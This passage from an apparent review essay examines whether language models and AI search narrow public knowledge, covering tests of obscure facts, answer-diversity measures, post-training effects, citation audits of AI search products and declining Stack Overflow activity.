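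Further training can overwrite what a model has learned. Li cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models retain fewer facts over successive stages of fine-tuning (additional training on narrower data). Le's experiment with research abstracts is consistent with this, since inherited weights worsened the loss of rare words.

Released models that seem to have forgotten facts may instead be declining to answer. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus models on Li's questions fell from about 74% for version 4.6 to 62% for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop largely to the later versions refusing much more often. When Li deducted points for wrong answers, the order of the versions largely reversed. The sentence-completion test that Calderon and colleagues used could help settle such cases, because a model that can still finish the original sentence after post-training hasn't lost the fact.

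### Questions with more than one answer

Most of these tests accept only one answer per question. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions had several possible answers, and Li tried to remove questions that large models answer differently. This makes scoring reliable but excludes disputed knowledge, where minority perspectives are most likely to differ from the majority.

Pan and colleagues tested 32 models on questions for which sources document at least two different answers. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. Kimi K3 did best, giving every documented answer to 52% of the questions and only some of them to another 45%. Models were more likely to give every documented answer when more documents supported the less common one. Additional support for the more common answer mainly helped them give at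 least one.

A model that gives only one date may have stored the other but excluded it as an error, and the excluded date may well be wrong. Reasoning raised the share of complete answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 14 percentage points, so the model had stored at least some of the versions it left out when answering without reasoning. But for 19% of the questions, none of the 32 models gave a complete answer.

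Two dates are also much simpler than two perspectives. A model could list both sides of a religious dispute and still describe one of them only in its opponents' terms, just as modern readers know Basilides through his opponents' accounts. Asked about a practice such as making a salve, a model could earn full marks for naming larch resin and tallow without giving usable instructions.

Tests also cover some parts of the world better than others. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted web text by region and cultural topic and found some text for every combination it examined. The amount of text varied more than a hundredfold between regions, and 21% of the combinations had no test of what models know.

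Test writers often start from databases such as Wikidata, but models may hold knowledge that these databases lack. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a collection of about 1.6 million people, places and other subjects extracted from a language model. In a sample of 1,000, 37% were missing from Wikidata. Some of these may be real subjects that Wikidata's volunteers haven't added, and others may be inventions. Telling them apart requires an independent record. Similarly, nobody can write or mark a test question about the salve without having read the priest's book or a copy of it.

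## Measurements of the range of claims and views in model answers

A model that can supply an obscure fact on request may never include it in other answers. To find the range of content that models offer, researchers ask them open questions many times and measure how much the answers differ.

Counting the distinct claims isn't enough, because a model could make one claim in almost every answer and each of the others only once. Ecologists have the same problem when one species dominates a forest. Many of them use Hill-Shannon diversity, which gives the number of equally common items that would provide the same variety. If pᵢ is the share of statements that make claim i, the score is

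D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the exponent is about 0.94 and the score is about 2.6. A model that scores 2,000 produces twice the variety of claims of one that scores 1,000.

Very rare claims hardly affect the score. Adding a fifth claim that makes up one statement in a thousand to the four equally common ones raises the score from 4 to about 4.03. A model could stop mentioning the larch salve without noticeably changing the score, so the measure is better at detecting general narrowing than the loss of a rare item.

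### Seventy million claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues scored 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. They chose 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as nuclear weapons, and the rest were mostly people and events from 12 countries, such as the Berlin Wall. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". It answered them once from memory and once using passages from web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

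This produced 1.7 million answers, which another language model split into 70 million claims. The researchers then grouped claims that meant the same thing, putting two together only if each implied the other. Looser comparisons of meaning can miss contradictions. One common program gave "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its opposite a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. The stricter grouping also made mistakes. In a check, about 14% of the similar claims it had left out of a group belonged there, which inflates the scores somewhat.

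A sample of a given size captures a smaller share of a varied source than of a repetitive one. To compare models fairly, Wright and colleagues estimated how much of each model's range they had captured from the numbers of claims that appeared exactly once and exactly twice. They then cut the samples down to the same estimated coverage.

Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier. This is good evidence that a new generation of models need not offer a narrower range of claims than the last.

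GPT-5 was the best model tested, with an average score of 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% more. The true gap was probably wider, because the search results covered less of their full range than the models' answers did. The search baseline was also modest, since the researchers searched only for the name of each topic. Models newer than GPT-5 may have closed the gap.

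Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) considerably widened the range of claims in model answers. Models had an average diversity score of about 940 when answering from memory and scored about 660 higher with retrieved passages. The gain was larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from the other countries, and it correlated strongly with the variety of the search results (0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which may have limited what they found about other places.

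Larger models scored lower. Models with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 220 points above medium-sized ones, while those with 27 billion or more scored about 190 below. This is compatible with Li's finding that larger models know more obscure facts, because a model can know more and still give much the same answer each time. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic. Smaller models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their scores because every new claim is counted, whether or not it is true.

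For eight countries, the researchers also compared the claims the models made from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five of the eight, the claims that matched the English articles were significantly more varied than those that matched the local ones. No country showed the reverse. But all the requests were in English, and a question in Korean might bring out claims that an English one doesn't. Longer English articles would also give the models more claims to match.

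The study left out very obscure topics because it required each topic to have an English Wikipedia article rated at least C, a middling quality grade. The rising scores therefore show that models offer a wider range of claims about well-documented subjects, but not whether they do so for subjects such as village remedies or minor sects.

### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found striking sameness in model answers. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, had each model answer every request 50 times, and reported 25 of the models in detail. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Comparing two lists gave a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

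In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

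Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agree that the answers are concentrated but think the similarity scores exaggerate the concentration. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and these had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. This suggests that some of the sameness is real, but much of the raw score comes from answering the same request.

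Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about time. About 80% of the answers mentioned a river. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, the Hill-Shannon score was just 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Across all 12, the average similarity between answers from the same model was about 0.8, so these newer models were no less repetitive by that measure than those Jiang and colleagues tested.

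People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might often make the same comparison. Neither team had human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The rise that Wright and colleagues found is compatible with the sameness in these experiments because the two methods measure different things. When Wright and colleagues applied the similarity measure to their own data, most of the improvement over time disappeared, along with the effects of RAG and model size, though GPT-5 still stood out as more varied. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lake and colleagues, which found that after post-training a model can put more views into each answer while its answers become more alike. A count of claims rises as each answer covers more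 views, even if a comparison of whole answers shows that they repeat each other.

For one reader, an answer that covers five views may be better than an answer that gives one of the five at random. But if every reader gets the same five, a sixth view is missing from every answer.

### A comparison with human writers

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared models with human writers, which the metaphor experiments did not do. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and had five models from different companies answer the same questions. Within a debate, 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3% of the models'.

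One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended basic hygiene and warned against an anxious pursuit of sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Another writer argued that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and that psychology alone can't explain them. None of the models' standard answers included that argument.

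The models' supporting arguments also overlapped more than people's did, even when both defended the same position. People tended to cite a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to use general principles and hedge more.

Newspaper editors invite contributors partly because they expect them to disagree, so ordinary people answering alone would probably produce fewer unique arguments than these writers did. The models also had only the question to work from, while the writers could draw on their own careers and grievances. Still, the gap persisted in longer essays from the *Boston Review*, where 79% of human arguments and 18% of the models' were unique. It also appeared in six recent forums, most of them too new for three of the five models to have trained on.

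### How post-training narrows answers

Much of the narrowing happens in post-training. A standard method gives each answer a reward, often estimated from human preferences, and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe how this can turn a slight preference into near-total dominance. For two possible answers, the ideal result of the training is

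new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model gives the majority view 60% of the time and a minority view 40%, and the majority view earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 10, the minority view's share falls to about 20%. With β = 50, it falls to less than 0.5%. The model may still hold the information, but a reader would need to ask hundreds of times to come across it by chance.

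A small difference in reward can arise simply because raters like what is familiar. *Argument Collapse* reports a test of two reward models, the programs that score answers in place of human raters during post-training. Both scored essays with common arguments higher than essays with unique ones in about two-thirds to three-quarters of debates. Common arguments may be common because they are good, and the study didn't assess which arguments were better.

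Post-training usually has several stages, and researchers disagree about which one most reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes this loss to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finds that the earlier stage, in which a model imitates example answers, preserves variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that which stage is responsible depends on the examples. They studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish a copy from every stage, and measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning.

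The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of its variety when it learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. A version trained further on examples from more sources lost 38% during imitation, then another 23 percentage points when it trained on preferred and rejected answers. Both ended up with a little over a third of the original variety. Versions that skipped imitation and preference training and learned only by trial and error kept 93% on average.

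The reasoning version's loss resembles model collapse, but it came from a narrow set of examples in a single generation.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On a programming test, only 38% of Olmo 3's decline in variety came from narrowing among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Readers may also welcome a narrower range if the quality is higher. The fully trained versions wrote much more uniform stories than the original, yet an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. On questions about contested values, where there are no mistakes to remove, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety.

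*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* also describes a 2025 study of conceptual variety by Murthy and colleagues, who had models play many people and asked them about associations between ideas. Models trained on human or AI ratings gave less varied answers across these simulated people than models that had only learned to follow instructions.

Post-training can make a model less able to express a view, even on request. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether to put individual freedom or the group first. The models soon chose that side nearly every time when the prompt didn't specify a view. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the assigned view.

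Training the models only to recognise which answer fits which view restored much of the lost ability, but the default preference largely stayed. These experiments were deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. Still, they show that a view a model doesn't express by default can become hard to elicit, even if no one deletes it from the training data.

### Asking for more variety

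The simplest way to get a wider range of answers from a model is to ask for one. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, had ten models write about well-known people in various professions. In ten separate answers, a model typically named only two to four different people. Asking for several names at once, or for someone else in a follow-up question, produced more valid names from every model. Even so, the ten models together named only 2–24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. Some models also started making people up when asked for more names. For Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid.

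Rewording a request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be due to chance.

The gains are smallest for the rarest views. When Kim and colleagues asked for essays that differed as much as possible, each model covered about half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together covered 98% of the arguments made by several people, but only 68% of those made by only one. About half of the models' new arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Some of these may be worthwhile, but they can't replace the missing views.

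Changing how a model picks its words has less effect on variety. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, hardly increased the number of valid names in the experiments by Kirsten and colleagues. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a rule meant to allow more variety without producing nonsense, 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence against such methods in general, because human ratings have never shown that min-p increases variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also starts from the observation that existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful variety.

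Another approach, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls verbalized sampling, is to have the model list several answers with a probability for each, and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can also alter the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to list unrelated words, and each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families. Adjusting the models' weights cut the share of the top ten words by about 10 percentage points, but a more varied vocabulary does not show that a model's answers contain more varied knowledge.

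Peterson found that specific requests produce more varied answers than a general request for diversity. He asked four models from 2023 and 2024 what philosophers say human well-being depends on, and scored from 0 to 1 how evenly the answers were spread over 2,693 names and traditions. Adding the word "diverse" made little difference. Asking for thinkers from one named region at a time, such as China or the Islamic world, raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.86. But users have to know that a tradition exists to ask for it by name. Across all the prompts, Aristotle came up 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times.

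### How much variety is desirable

None of these scores has an obvious target value. A model that made up many cures for burns would score very high on Hill-Shannon diversity. Kirsten and colleagues avoid this by counting only valid answers, but this requires a list of valid answers, and Wikipedia's lists are incomplete in ways that probably resemble the models' own gaps.

Peterson proposes three standards. Under strong uniform representativeness, every valid item is equally likely to appear. This would suit a random draw from a list of chemical elements, but someone with a burn would be as likely to hear about larch resin as about cool water. The result would also depend on how finely the list is divided, since splitting one tradition into ten branches would give it ten times the space.

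Minimal representativeness requires only that every valid item has some chance of appearing in a model's answer. This minimum is useful because a rule that cuts off unlikely words can reduce an item's chance to zero. But a remedy that appears once in a billion answers still meets the standard, even though almost no reader would see it.

Task-pragmatic representativeness makes each item's chance of appearing in an answer proportional to its weight for the task. For example, a doctor would want common diseases first, with the weights adjusted for the patient's country. This is the most sensible of the three kinds for everyday questions, but somebody has to choose the weights.

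Peterson illustrates the difficulty with a related standard that weights groups of people by their size. He had two small models, Phi-2 and a version of Llama 2, list twenty languages 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because there are more than 300 sign languages and each has far fewer users than Italian. Whether the models underrepresented sign languages therefore depends on whether one counts languages or people. The models are also far too old for the numbers to describe current ones.

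Developers could build such a choice into post-training. Dierking and colleagues propose a method in which the developer sets how often each view should appear, and the model learns to give the best answers it can within those shares. In their experiments, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target while still improving the model on another measure.

Including views in proportion to how many people hold them would do little for rare knowledge, however. A tradition with one follower in a million people would appear in one answer in a million. Its followers would gain more from a model that describes the tradition accurately when asked about it and mentions that less common traditions exist when asked a general question.

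## Audits of which sources AI search retrieves and cites

AI search products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so their answers depend partly on which pages they fetch. Companies publish little about how their products choose those pages, so researchers audit the products from outside by sending thousands of questions and recording which sources the answers cite.

### From a question to a cited answer

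Google shows AI Overviews, the summaries that usually sit above its ordinary results, only for some searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They got an overview for 65% of the questions and 9.5% of the other searches. Someone who types "how did people in the Alps treat burns" is therefore more likely to get an overview than someone who types "larch salve".

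The model then turns the question into searches. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, splits one question into many. One of these searches might combine "larch" with "burns", which could help the model find the salve. But a model that has never come across the remedy will probably search for "traditional burn treatments", which thousands of other pages match better.

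Next, the search engine ranks the pages in its index. Ordinary engines rank by factors including relevance, authority and reputation (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*). A volunteer's transcription with few links pointing to it does badly on authority and reputation. Some sites are also missing because their publishers opted out. During the audit by Xu and colleagues, publishers could keep their text out of overviews only by using settings that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search.

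The software picks what seem to be the most relevant passages from the best-ranked pages. If the priest wrote "for scalds" instead of "for burns", the software may miss his recipe even though it has found the page.

Finally, the model writes one answer from the passages and attaches citations. It can leave out what a passage says, or use a page without citing it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages a model apparently visited from those it cited. An audit of citations can therefore show that a source is missing, but it can seldom show which step excluded it.

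Xu and colleagues also checked 98,020 claims from the overviews against the cited pages and found no clear support for 11%. The true figure may be as low as about 5%, because they couldn't read cited pages on social media. This check can find claims the model added, but finding what it left out would require starting from the sources and looking for their contents in the answer.

### Google's move to AI answers in 2026

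In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users a year after its debut. Google also introduced a search box for long questions, images and files, and let people continue from an overview into AI Mode. It promised "information agents" that watch the web for subscribers and send them summaries of changes, so that they don't have to search.

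Boero (2026) reported in *Google lance aujourd'hui la plus grosse révolution de son histoire* that France, which had no overviews in 2025, got them and AI Mode from Google on 22 July 2026. In August, Kerns (2026) described in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* overviews that opened fully expanded on desktop computers and took up much of the page. By late November, a button on Google's home page let users switch between ordinary search and AI Mode, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*.

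Ordinary search results still appear, and Google has made some changes that favour websites. In October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources. The largest audits collected their data before most of these changes.

### Wider or narrower than ordinary search

The main evidence that AI search narrows the range of sources comes from *The Rise of AI Search* by Aral, Li and Zuo (2026). They ran 11,372 English searches in seven countries in late 2024 and repeated them in 243 countries in the second half of 2025. Compared with ordinary search results, AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most-visited websites and less often to sites with fewer visitors.

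Most other audits suggest the opposite. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, the five most-cited sites received 20% of the links, compared with 47% for the top five in the ordinary results on the same pages. About 30% of the sites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results.

In July and August 2025, Zhang and colleagues put 55,936 queries to six AI search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, and compared the results with those from ordinary Google and Bing. They measured how concentrated the citations were with the Gini index, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few sites get nearly all. All six products scored lower than both ordinary engines. They also tended to cite less popular sites, and 37% of all the domains in the study appeared only in AI answers.

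*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that 89% of the sites in ordinary search results were among the million most popular, compared with 81–86% for five AI systems. More than 40% of the links in AI Overviews were not among the top 100 ordinary results. One of the AI systems cited the largest share of sites outside the top million, yet its median source was more popular than that of ordinary search, ranking 1,124th compared with 2,352nd.

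Less-visited sites don't necessarily hold rare knowledge. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited more sites outside the top 100,000 than ordinary Google did, but that generative search was significantly less likely to cite government and educational institutions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a similar shift for medical questions, from universities and government health services towards commercial publishers. Public archives and university libraries hold much rare material, so a shift from them to obscure commercial sites could make rare knowledge harder to find while the citations look more varied.

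### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport. For these searches, 50% of the ordinary links led to social media and video platforms, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. The overviews probably look less concentrated largely because they link less often to a few giant platforms, each of which counts as one site however many people post on it. If a boatbuilder shows how to caulk a hull on YouTube and an overview cites a small company's blog instead, measured concentration falls, but the overview leaves out the boatbuilder's knowledge.

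Aral and colleagues took most of their searches from older research collections, and two-thirds of all their searches were questions. The high share of questions helps explain why they saw AI overviews for 67% of US searches in 2025, while Xu and colleagues saw them for only 14% in 2026. If two-thirds of the searches in Xu and colleagues' study had been questions, the rates they measured for questions and other searches would have produced overviews for about 46% of searches.

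The audits also used different measures. Aral and colleagues averaged the share of popular sites within each search, while several other audits counted distinct sites across all searches. A product that cited Wikipedia and a different obscure site in every search would look narrow by the first method and very broad by the second. This may explain an apparent contradiction in Aral and colleagues' own data, where 23% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from their list of the top million, compared with 21% for ordinary results.

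The Gini index also tends to be lower when there are fewer links. Suppose a search engine takes half its links from one giant site and the rest from small sites that it never repeats. Its index is about 0.17 after four links and 0.48 after a hundred, even though the giant site's share is the same. The AI products that Zhang and colleagues tested gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search, and the researchers suspect that this lowered the Gini scores of Gemini and Grok. The comparison behind their 37% also favors AI, because they pooled six AI products but used only the first pages of two ordinary search engines. The top-five shares from Xu and colleagues depend much less on the number of links.

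The direction of a result can depend on how much of the search results page researchers compare with the overviews. Xu and colleagues rated the sources in overviews as more credible than those on the first page as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top three links.

On balance, AI search seems to give each reader fewer sources but to draw them from a wider set of sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites audits going back to 2019 in which ordinary search engines already took most of their news from a small number of outlets.

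An AI overview can draw on a wide set of sites and still give a narrow answer. Aral and colleagues measured how much the sentences within each overview differed in meaning, and did the same for the text snippets in ordinary search results. The overviews varied less on every topic, even after a program had paraphrased both to remove differences in style. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an overview answers one question, while ten snippets from ten websites include material that is off the point.

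### Languages and countries

In one comparison of AI search, the choice of company affected how concentrated the cited sources were far more than the choice of language did. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) measured a Gini index of 0.895 for Baidu's AI answers in Chinese, 0.500 for Google's in Chinese and 0.462 for Google's in English. Baidu's most-cited site received 27% of its citations, compared with 6.6% and 5.5% for Google's.

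*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Chinese AI search products rarely cited a selection of major English-language sites, apart from technical ones such as GitHub. Some Chinese sources appeared in only one product. For example, Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, appeared only in Baidu's Wenxin.

*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), an audit in several languages, found that 18% of 21,033 domains received at least 80% of the citations. Wikipedia received the most, at just over 4%. Most of these audits found a similar pattern, with a few sites cited often and many cited rarely, though questions about brands are very different from questions about folk medicine. The many rarely cited sites don't guarantee much variety for readers in small countries, since Wright and colleagues found that retrieval widened the range of claims less for some countries'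 topics than for others.

### How often readers open the sources

A citation to a rare source could lead readers to the rest of what it contains, but few follow the links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI overview, people clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The researchers counted only the first three cited links, and the questions that produce overviews may differ from those that don't.

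Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid the second problem with an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 US users in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the overviews and moved the other results up, and hardly anyone noticed. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to an average of 0.38 outside websites, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with overviews and 54% without. People whose overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8% and report that links inside overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

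The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. For everyday questions, those results are mostly from well-known sites, so obscure sites had few clicks to lose. But when somebody searches for something very rare, the only page about it may well be the top result.

AI answers can broaden the range of topics people read about, even if they reduce clicks. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 *Washington Post* readers in October and November 2024. Everyone searched the same archive, but some readers also got an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Those readers searched 29% more often. The ten most popular topics made up 37% of what they consumed as a group, compared with 41% for the others, and the effective number of topics rose from 44.4 to 46.4.

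This is good evidence against the idea that AI answers always push people towards what is already popular. But much of the effect comes from counting an answer as read once it appears on screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, individual readers' choices were no more varied than before, although the group's reading still shifted towards less popular topics. The experiment also used only one newspaper's archive, where editors had already approved every source.

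### Whether rankings favour model-written text

If the software that ranks pages were biased toward text written by models, equally good pages written by people could rank lower. Many systems now use dense retrievers, which turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's.

According to *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Dai and colleagues discovered in 2024 that such retrievers tend to rank model-written passages above human-written ones, a tendency they called source bias. The usual test has a model rewrite a human passage without changing its meaning, then compares how the retriever ranks the two versions. *Perplexity Trap* attributes the bias to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It argues that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, and that models write a lot of such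 text.

Later work found a less general effect. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained retrievers on different collections and found that the direction of the bias depended on the collection. Training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions and passages, consistently produced a preference for model-written text, while training on NQ320K produced a clear preference for human text. A third collection had no consistent effect. Perplexity didn't predict which text a retriever would prefer. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests instead that retrievers learn to reward superficial features of writing that happen to correlate with relevance in the training examples, and that model-written text also has these features.

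Some retrievers therefore do have this preference, but developers could probably train it away. Nobody outside the companies knows how strong it is in commercial search, which also relies on links and reputation.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The share of AI-generated text among the pages these products could have chosen is unknown, so the result doesn't show whether they favor such text or avoid it.

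### Model-written pages that feed later answers

Even a neutral ranking can displace human-written pages if enough model-written pages join the index. If a model reads five pages chosen at random from ten human-written pages on a subject, each page has a 50% chance of being read. If one model-written page is then added per round, the index holds 30 pages on the subject after 20 rounds, and each human-written page's chance falls to 17%.

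The new pages also resemble the ones that were already being retrieved. If a model writes a page from the five passages it has retrieved, that page can't include a salve mentioned only in a sixth passage that it didn't retrieve. The next search then has six pages that omit the salve instead of five.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) simulates this kind of contamination over 20 rounds. The researchers collected 10,000 web pages from Google's results, ten per question, and had a small OpenAI model write 20 more for each question. In one version, the model combined and polished existing search results, as a content farm might. In another, it wrote misleading pages without using the originals.

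*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a model whose own answers become its sources, and its responses collapse as a result. The simulation has three versions. In the first, the model's pages replace all the original references, and in the second they replace one per round. Both force the human pages out by design. The third keeps the originals in the pool, much like the training experiments that keep old data, and makes them compete with the model's pages in a search. It is the most realistic of the three, but it adds no new human pages because the researchers would have had to guess how many people write and how often.

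A real search engine also filters spam and can remove pages from its index, so these simulations don't predict what will happen to the web. They show that the range of sources a search system retrieves can narrow without any model being retrained. A better ranking could bring back the neglected human-written pages as long as they stay online.

### Change over time and readers' memory

Knowledge collapse happens over time, so a single audit can't detect it. Aral and colleagues came closest by repeating the same searches a year apart. The share of Covid searches with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%, which shows how much one company's policy can change a result in a year. But they report both years together when comparing sources, so readers can't tell whether the range of sources in AI search was narrowing or widening.

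Researchers who repeat an audit would also have to separate changes in the product from changes in the web. Asking the same questions each time helps, provided they also save copies of the pages that existed then. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that trending searches may not represent unusual ones, and a reader looking for the salve would type something that never trends. Researchers could instead start from documents that few sites mention, write questions that only those documents answer, and check every year whether AI search still finds them.

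Citations and clicks are also poor evidence of what people learn, because someone may remember an answer without opening any links or forget the pages they did open. Agarwal and Sen asked their participants about satisfaction, which doesn't measure knowledge. Lee and colleagues propose experiments that vary the AI answer while keeping the question and articles the same, to see how well readers understand the subject. Testing memory would require a second round of questions some weeks later, including some about details the answer left out.

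## Observations of Wikipedia, forums, research and the open web

The economic models predict that people who can ask an AI will do less of the work that produces public knowledge. Programmers' forums and Wikipedia are good places to check this because both have dated contributions from long before chatbots existed. But a fall in contributions could mean that people stopped working things out, worked them out with a chatbot and told nobody else, or published them on another site.

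### Questions that programmers stopped posting

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with four sites whose users were less likely to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Two were mathematics forums, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The other two were programming forums for Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

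The researchers used the comparison sites to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. For example, if posts fall by 28% on Stack Overflow and by 10% elsewhere, Stack Overflow's relative fall is 20%, because the 72% of posts that remain there is 20% lower than the 90% that remain elsewhere. The relative fall averaged 15% in the first six months after the release and had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by about 10%, though this estimate is less certain. The researchers consider 25% a minimum, since ChatGPT probably had some effect on the comparison sites too.

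Posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, while posts by people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before fell by a little over a fifth, and those by experts by about 15%. The votes that posts received hardly changed. Experienced users mainly cut back on answers, perhaps because a shrinking audience offers less recognition. However, the paper cites work by Burtch and colleagues that found a sharp fall among new users, so it isn't settled who left.

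Weekly posts on Stack Overflow were already falling before ChatGPT, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and dropped to 40,000 within six months of its release. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
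| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions fell by 47% in the eight and a half years before ChatGPT and by 99% in the four years after it. Many programmers blame the earlier decline on moderators who closed questions quickly and on a harsh tone towards beginners. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older months have had more time for deletions, so the true fall is probably steeper.

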